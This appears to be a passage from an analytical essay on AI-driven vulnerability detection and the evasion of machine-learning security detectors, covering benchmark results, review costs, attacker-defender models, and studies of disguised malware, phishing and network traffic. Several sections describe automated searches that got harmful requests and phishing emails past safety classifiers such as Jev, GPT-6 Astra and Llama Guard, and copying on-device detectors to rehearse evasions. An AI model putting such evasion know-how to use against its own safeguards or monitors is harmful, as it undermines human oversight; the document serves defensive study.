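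If four attempts score 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, their advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5. Training then makes the choices in the last two attempts more likely and those in the first two less likely. For Antares-3B, this training raised the benchmark score from 0.198 to 0.223 and made results more consistent from run to run.

Every project in this stage contained a known flaw, and the scoring discouraged Antares from declaring a project clean too soon. The model therefore had no practice at recognizing code without the flaw.

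### What the benchmark measures

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) describes VLoc Bench, a test with 500 tasks. Each task pairs a real project just before a security fix with the same project just after it. The model receives a general description of one type of weakness and may use up to 15 read-only commands. In the unpatched version, it has to name the files that the developers changed in the fix.

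The score for this half is File F1. If *P* is the share of named files that are correct and *R* is the share of correct files that the model names, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the developers changed three files and a model returns four, two of which are correct. Then precision (*P*) is 0.5, recall (*R*) is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57. A model that returns no correct file scores zero. The published score is the average over all 500 tasks.

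The true negative rate is the share of patched projects for which the model correctly names no file. A model that runs out of commands before answering also counts as correct, so the rate can make an indecisive model look careful.

| | File F1, unpatched | True negative rate, patched | Cost of 500 unpatched tasks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | 0.223 | 3.4% | $0.82 | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, highest setting | 0.229 | 27.9% | $141 | 5 hours |
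| GLM-5.2 | 0.186 | 58.2% | $12.50 | 50 minutes |
| Semgrep | 0.086 | 91.2% | – | – |
| IBM's 1-billion-parameter model, before Cisco's training | 0.000 | 100% | – | – |

All the F1 scores are low. Antares-3B and GPT-5.5 each identified exactly the right files in about 10% of tasks and no correct files in over 60%. In 38.4% of tasks, none of the 27 models identified any correct files.

The near-tie with GPT-5.5 also calls for some caution because Cisco built both the specialist and the benchmark. Vijay and colleagues checked that none of the test projects appeared in the reinforcement-learning data, but Antares was trained with the same kind of task, tools and scoring, and GPT-5.5 presumably was not. Safety training may also lower some general models' scores on security work. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that it partly explains why GPT-5 scored half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini.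 They tested nothing newer than GPT-5.5, and they left out Anthropic's models because a single run with Claude Opus 4.8 would have cost over $600.

GPT-5.5 cost $141, which is 172 times the $0.82 for Antares-3B. Antares-3B was also about 20 times faster. The paper gives a "170×" cost range between GPT-5.5 and the smallest specialist, Antares-350M, but that model cost $0.60, so the ratio is 235. Antares-3B is the more useful comparison because Antares-350M scored only 0.135.

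### Alarms on code that is already fixed

The results on patched projects make Antares much less attractive. Antares-3B correctly named no file in only 3.4% of them, and it named no file in about 4% of the unpatched ones. It seems to report something almost every time, whether or not the flaw is there. GPT-5.5 did only a little better, naming no file in about 16% of unpatched projects and in 19% or 28% of patched ones, depending on the setting. Semgrep, a rule-based tool, reported nothing on most patched projects, but a tool that never reports anything would get a perfect score on them, as IBM's untrained model did.

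The paper that introduced Antares covered only the unpatched half of the benchmark. The patched results appear in the separate benchmark paper.

Reviewing these alarms can easily cost more than the scan. On 500 patched projects, Antares-3B would raise about 483 false alarms and GPT-5.5 about 361. If a reviewer who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each, reviewing them costs $4,830 for Antares-3B and $3,610 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 costs more to run but is cheaper overall if each review takes more than about 70 seconds. Some of the alarms may be real, since a project with one flaw fixed can still have others, but the benchmark cannot check this.

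Antares can also check a project for many types of weakness, one at a time, though most will usually be absent. If it flagged absent weaknesses as often as it flags repaired ones, checking a clean project for 50 types would raise about 48 false alarms. A defender could have a larger model check each alarm, but GPT-5.5 would be a weak filter because it also reports flaws in most patched projects. It would cost about 28 cents per alarm if it did a full search.

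### The queue after detection

In Project Glasswing, detection got ahead of the later stages. According to Anthropic's May 2026 update, its partners found more than ten thousand flaws, all of high or critical severity. The Aspen Digital summary cited at the start put only hundreds in that range. Mythos Preview had found another 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical, and 90.6% were real flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

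By September the total had reached 26,153 findings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculates that fewer than 10% of them had reached a maintainer. At that pace, reporting the rest would take almost four more years. In 18 cases, someone had already patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity also notes that Anthropic's detailed public record listed 202 findings as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421.

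Severity is hard to judge from code alone. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a flaw in Temporal, a program for running business processes. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal password to use it.

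Even so, 90.6% is far better than the one real defect in 30 findings that Gemma produced with nano-analyzer. The true gap is probably smaller, since reviewers may have started with the most promising candidates. If an expert needs an hour at $60 to check each finding, review costs $66 per real flaw at the 90.6% rate and $1,800 at Gemma's rate. According to Help Net Security, finding a flaw worth acting on with Mythos Preview costs a few thousand dollars, while the researcher using Gemma spent about $12. On those figures, the total cost per real flaw is fairly similar, although a lock-up bug is probably worth less than a typical Glasswing finding.

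### Attackers with the same scanner

Anyone can download nano-analyzer and the open models it uses, but Cisco vets people before they can download its two smaller Antares models and keeps Antares-3B for its own products, according to Axios' *Cisco open-sources AI models for bug hunting*. These restrictions may keep Antares from some attackers, but Simecek and colleagues got good results with open general models that anyone may use.

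False alarms create less work for an attacker than for a defender. If one alarm in 30 is real, an attacker who needs a single flaw has to check about 30 alarms, while a defender who wants to fix 100 flaws has to check about 3,000. But many real flaws are not useful for breaking in. If only one in 20 is, the attacker has to check about 600 alarms.

The attacker then needs an exploit, and small models seem weakest at that stage. The full FreeBSD attack needed over 1,000 bytes of instructions, but the flaw allowed only 304 at a time, so Mythos Preview split the attack across 15 requests. None of the inexpensive models proposed this when Fort described the problem, though several suggested other methods that he didn't test. Aisle doesn't claim to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. In Anthropic's own test, which removed some of Firefox's defenses, Mythos Preview turned known crashes in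 the browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits in 181 of 250 trials, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker might therefore search with a cheap model and pay for a stronger one only after finding something promising. With an open model, the search can run offline, out of reach of any detector. The strongest models run on their providers' servers, so the providers have a chance to notice or refuse a request for an exploit.

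Defenders have the advantage of going first on code they haven't released. Suppose each scan has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw, and the defender repairs everything that *m* scans find before the attacker runs *n* scans. The share of flaws the attacker finds is

$$0.6^m \times (1 - 0.6^n)$$

For a program with 100 flaws, this gives:

| Defender's scans | Found by an attacker who scans once | Found by an attacker who scans four times |
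|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 87 |
| One | 24 | 52 |
| Four | 5 | 11 |

A defender who puts in the same effort as an attacker still has the advantage, and scans are cheap enough to run several before every release. The formula treats all flaws as equally hard to find. In practice, both sides tend to find the easy ones, which helps a defender who has already repaired them.

The defender's advantage in the table depends on fixing the flaws it finds. If the defender scans four times but fixes only a tenth of them, an attacker who scans once finds about 37 flaws instead of 5. Companies can fix their own code quickly, and Anthropic reports that they used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source code already in use is harder to protect, because attackers can scan the same public files and repairs often depend on volunteers. Anthropic expects language models to help defenders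 more than attackers in the long run, as defenders learn to fix flaws before new code ships, but it warns that attackers could gain more in the short term.

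## Attackers who study the detector

An attacker facing a live detector can keep changing an email, a file or a stream of packets until it gets through, whereas source code stays the same while a scanner reads it. The fifth premise is that attackers can't find and exploit a weakness that the detectors share. It could fail if a detector handles unfamiliar inputs badly, if an attacker can copy the detector and practice on it in private, or if every point runs the same model, so one disguise works everywhere.

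### Pages unlike the training data

Sophos's deployed classifier gave the login pages from GPT-4's seven fake shops a score of 0.0003 each, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), even though the pages weren't designed to evade it. Referring uncertain cases to a larger model wouldn't have helped, because the classifier was wrong with high confidence, as GuardChain was on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

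Sophos then retrained the classifier twice, once with a single fake page and once with five. The table shows the scores on pages left out of training.

| Shop | Deployed classifier | Trained on one fake page | Trained on five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, curtains, perfumes, sunglasses | 0.0003 | 0.8164 | – |
| Cushions | 0.0003 | 0.8164 | 0.8244 |
| Bags | 0.0003 | 0.5001 | 0.5100 |

Training on one example raised the scores of five unseen pages to 0.82. But those five scores match to four decimal places, which suggests that the pages looked almost identical to the classifier. It may have learned to recognize one page rather than a type of scam. The bag shop page reached only 0.50, and four more training examples barely changed its score. A company that blocks only high-scoring pages, to limit false alarms, would still let it through.

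Retraining is harder when the attacker responds to it. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) reports that malware evaded both standard classifiers and those with basic retraining on disguised samples up to 90% of the time. When the researchers instead trained attack and defense against each other in repeated rounds, evasion fell to between 0% and 1.89%, and the average effort needed for a successful evasion rose by up to 100 times. The test covered three malware families and one attack tool, so a different kind of disguise might still work.

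*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) found much less benefit. Its detector was designed to keep up as malware changes. Training it on program files that an attack had rewritten made it only slightly harder to evade and much worse at detecting ordinary malware. The original detector already resisted that attack surprisingly well, which left less room for improvement.

### Practicing on a copy

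When a company ships a model on every phone, attackers get a copy too. They can test disguises on it as often as they like, and the company never sees the failures. An intruder who rehearses this way may need only one live attempt, as in the coverage calculation.

Attackers can usually copy the model from an app. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 41% of apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected, and that 66% of the protected ones could still be extracted, so about 80% were open to copying. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) describes a tool that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83%. Encryption is a weak defense because the phone has to decrypt the model to run it. Attackers can then take it from memory, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI. These figures are for apps in general, and security companies may protect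 their detectors better.

One defense is to make part of the decision on a server, as Chrome does when it sends Gemini Nano's signals to Safe Browsing. An attacker with a copy of the local model then can't be sure of the final result. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) measured how much secrecy helps a malware detector with three layers. The first checks files for signatures, byte patterns from known malware. The second uses a model to examine the file without running it, and the third uses a model to judge the program's behavior in an emulator. In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of disguised files when the attacker didn't know the signatures and about 25% when the attacker did.

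Ponte and colleagues point out, however, that an attacker who gets past the local layers may compromise the machine before the cloud server returns a verdict. The machine could hold the file until then, but this would also delay harmless files, and a laptop without a connection would get no verdict.

Their results also show a weakness in using fast models as filters. The standard version took at least 4 seconds per file on average. A version about ten times faster sent only uncertain files to the emulator, and it still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false-positive rate of about 1%. But an attacker could skip its third layer by making a file look clearly harmless to the second. The third layer was also weak because its training set had shrunk from 67,611 reports to 3,373, and it stopped almost none of the disguised files that reached it.

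Another defense is to limit how often anyone can query the detector. Li, Huang and colleagues tested this indirectly in *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), using Jev, a fast commercial model that answers preset questions with probabilities and writes no text. An automated search could query Jev up to eight times for each harmful request Jev had blocked. The search got 5 of 50 requests through when it could read Jev's probabilities and 4 of 50 when it could read only the verdict. Hiding the probabilities raised the median number of queries in a successful search from four to six. A limit would therefore have to be very strict to matter, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it.

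### Disguised network traffic

Attackers may not need to query or copy the detector. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) tried to make traffic from a blocked application pass as traffic from a particular allowed one. They tested this against classifiers that identify an encrypted connection from its first 30 packets or fewer. They studied people evading government censorship, so the defender is the censor. An intruder sending stolen data out of a network faces a similar task and, like the users in the study, may control both ends of the connection.

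| Setting | VPN traffic | Mobile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 packets known in advance | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Only past packets known | 33.2% | 5.6% |
| Only past packets known, any wrong label counts | 56.3% | 41.9% |

The first row is an upper limit, since an intruder can't see the future packets of a live connection. An intruder's traffic must receive a label that the defender considers harmless, but any such label will do, so the realistic rate probably lies between the second and third rows. The large difference between the two kinds of traffic is a reason not to generalize from either.

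Wu and colleagues prepared their disguises on a local model and never queried the target, so limiting queries would do nothing against this attack. Keeping the exact model secret would do little, because with all 30 packets known, the disguises still worked on four separately trained classifiers with different designs.

In each of four further rounds, the defender retrained on disguised traffic and the attacker then adapted. The success rate on VPN traffic fell from 82.4% to 62.8%, 52.4%, 46.8% and finally 43.5%. Each reduction was a little over half the previous one. If that pattern continued, the rate would level off at about 39%.

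Reading more packets worked better than retraining. The attack's success rate was 43.6% with 50 packets and 26.1% with 100, while accuracy on undisguised traffic stayed about the same. But the attacker still disguised only the first 30 packets, and an attacker who knew about the change could disguise more. The defender also has to store more data for each connection and wait longer for a verdict. The short window that lets a detector run in a network switch therefore helps make the detector easy to fool.

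### Whether larger models are harder to fool

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models resist adaptive attackers better. If they did so by a wide margin, a defender might accept their cost and delay. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked text classifiers that had between 7.6 million and 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, one attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

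Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on attacked examples. After five rounds, the attacks' success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but smaller ones needed less computation, which favors small specialist models. Larger models also resisted slightly changed attacks better, though no size reliably resisted a very different version.

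At every model size tested, when the defender doubled the computation spent on this training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so very large models might eventually favor the defender. The comparison also somewhat understates the defender's position, because a defender trains once and can use the result in every copy of the model, while the attacker in these tests had to spend computation again on each message.

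Attacks on chatbots show a similar split. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found that a 14-fold increase in model size raised the computation needed for one class of attack 20-fold, but only 2.8-fold for a class that needs less computation. Much of the 20-fold increase occurs because larger models take more computation to run.

Giving a model more computation per decision looks more promising than giving it more parameters. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, gave two OpenAI reasoning models more time to reason. The success rate of many attacks fell, often toward zero, though there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation helps most when a model is already robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*,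 found the benefit in smaller open models too, but extra reasoning made the models less robust when attackers could read it. That is a problem for a model on the user's device, because an attacker with a copy can probably read everything it writes, whereas a company can hide the reasoning of a model on its own server.

Li and colleagues compared Jev directly with GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, under the same kind of automated search.

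| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per decision | 0.7 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Harmful requests that got through | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Phishing emails that got through | 6–7 of 50 | 13–20 of 50 |
| Time for the whole search on harmful requests | 200 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

Jev was no easier to fool than the general model, but the comparison favors Jev because most of the phrases in the search came from attacks on language models. The difference on harmful requests could also be due to chance. Jev wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 15% for GPT-6 Astra, and this strictness may partly explain why it was hard to get Jev to reverse a block. Jev is also unusually broad for a specialist model, since developers can ask it about almost anything.

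Jev's speed also helped the attacker. The search took about 40 seconds per success against Jev and 145 seconds against GPT-6 Astra. The whole search against Jev cost five cents.

General models also differed from one another. The strongest prepared attack on phishing detection got 29% of previously flagged emails past Jev and 33% past GPT-6 Astra, but only 8% to 11% past three versions of GLM, the open Chinese model. The GLM models also caught more phishing without any attack, 77% to 81%, compared with 62% for Jev and 64% for GPT-6 Astra. A defender would learn more from attacking the candidate models than from comparing their sizes.

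### One disguise for every machine

The usual reply to the problem of identical copies is to run detectors that make different mistakes. Suppose three detectors judge the same event, any one of them can raise the alarm, and each is blind to 10% of attack types. If their blind spots are independent, the share of attack types that all three miss is

$$0.1^3 = 0.001 = 0.1\%$$

As the coverage calculation showed, blind spots can account for most of an attacker's chance of getting in, so this would be a very large improvement. But three students distilled from one teacher may have learned the same mistakes. Let *c* be the share of attack types that all three miss for a common reason, and let the rest of each blind spot be independent. Then

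$$\text{joint blind spot} = c + (1-c)\left(\frac{0.1-c}{1-c}\right)^3$$

| Missed for a common reason | Missed by all three |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.07% |
| 5% | 5.01% |
| 8% | 8.00% |

The three students' combined blind spot is almost exactly the part they all share. If they share 8 of the 10 percentage points, the combined blind spot is 80 times as large as it would be if their errors were independent, and adding a fourth student would hardly help.

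Researchers have not measured how many errors three real security detectors share, but there are signs that they could share many. In one experiment in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a teacher model to write "tha" instead of "the". Its students picked up the error, and did so more strongly when training gave the teacher more weight (a higher α in the distillation formula). The result shows that errors can pass from teacher to student, but because this one was planted, it gives no estimate for ordinary errors.

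Models without a common teacher can share weaknesses too. *Teach Me to Trick* (2025) reports that images altered to fool a distilled student also fooled an unrelated network about 95% of the time. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (2026) compared several types of phishing classifier that used the same website features. All were very good at separating ordinary phishing sites from harmless ones, but a median of two changes was enough to evade each one. Changing the type of model didn't help because the same few features were easy to alter.

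Detectors with different training and inputs are less likely to fail together. Li and colleagues added a single sentence to phishing emails, and Llama Guard 3, a Meta safety classifier, missed 62% of those it had previously caught. On a different task, finding hidden instructions, the same sentence raised the detection rate of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 from 66% to 100%. Because the tasks differ, this doesn't test the two working together, but it shows that the same trick can make one detector miss more attacks and another catch more.

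Running three detectors on every event also produces more false alarms. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.1% and they rarely flag the same harmless events, the combined rate is close to 0.3%, or 3 million false alarms in the earlier billion-event example.

A cheaper arrangement is to put one detector at each point and vary which one it is. This protects against a different danger. Suppose a company has three entrances, each with its own independent detector, and the attacker can choose among them. The share of attack types that get past at least one is

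$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27\%$$

compared with 10% if all three entrances use the same detector. The variety gives the attacker more ways to get in somewhere, although most disguises now work at only one entrance. That is a good trade for a security vendor trying to stop one disguise from hitting thousands of customers at once. It is a bad one for a company that can't afford a single break-in, which should run the different detectors together on the same event.

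### Flaws in the detector's own software

Every detector is a program that reads whatever attackers send it, so adding detectors enlarges the attack surface. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), presented at the DEF CON security conference in August, described ten flaws in llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers and phones. Many other tools depend on llama.cpp, including Ollama, which Stratosphere Laboratory used on its Raspberry Pi.

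Tokarev and Itach, of the security company Cyera, showed that one flaw could let an attacker run code inside an Android app. Two others, in the program's server, scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity, though an attacker can trigger them remotely only if the owner has turned on an optional memory-saving feature. If an email filter had such a flaw, an attacker could take over the machine by sending a message that the filter should have blocked, and every machine running the same software would have the same flaw.

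This risk depends on the kind of detector. A lookup table in a network switch or a small decision tree needs far less code than a language model, and doesn't need llama.cpp. Defenders can also isolate the detector from the rest of the machine, so that an attacker who compromises it gains less.

Tokarev and Itach began reporting flaws in July 2025, and the llama.cpp project closed several of their reports without a fix. On June 1, 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched. The two researchers then published their own patches, but anyone using llama.cpp inside another product may have to wait for that product's developer to add them.

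### The attacker's search and the defender's updates

Even a good disguise stops working once the defender notices it and updates the detector. Suppose an attacker needs time *a* to find a working disguise, the defender needs time *u* to notice and block it, and the attacker then starts looking for another. The share of time during which the attacker has a working disguise is

$$\frac{u}{u+a}$$

| Defender's update | Search takes 1 hour | Search takes 100 hours |
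|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 63% |
| 1 day | 96% | 19% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1% |

Defenders need to update the detector quickly and make it harder for attackers to search for a way past it, because either measure achieves little alone. Repeated rounds of training can make the search harder, perhaps by a factor of 100, the best result in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*. Small models speed up updates because they are quick to retrain and send out. New training data can arrive every day, as Sophos's collection of unusual commands does, but the 2024 CrowdStrike crash is a reason to test updates before sending them to every machine.

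An attacker with a private copy of the detector can do better than the table suggests by finding several disguises in advance and switching to the next as soon as the defender blocks the current one. An update then has to block all of them, and retraining on one disguise may not do that, as the page for the bag shop showed.

The defender's slowest step is probably noticing a successful disguise, because it raises no alarm. If noticing takes 14 days, the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, and updating the detector takes another day, an attacker who needs 100 hours to find a new disguise has a working one 78% of the time. Cutting the update from a day to an hour only reduces this to 77%, while noticing within a day reduces it to 32%.

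A large general model could help here without being fast. It could recheck overnight the events that the small detectors had let through, starting with the most unusual ones. It would be too late to stop any attacks it found, but the small detectors could learn from them the next day.
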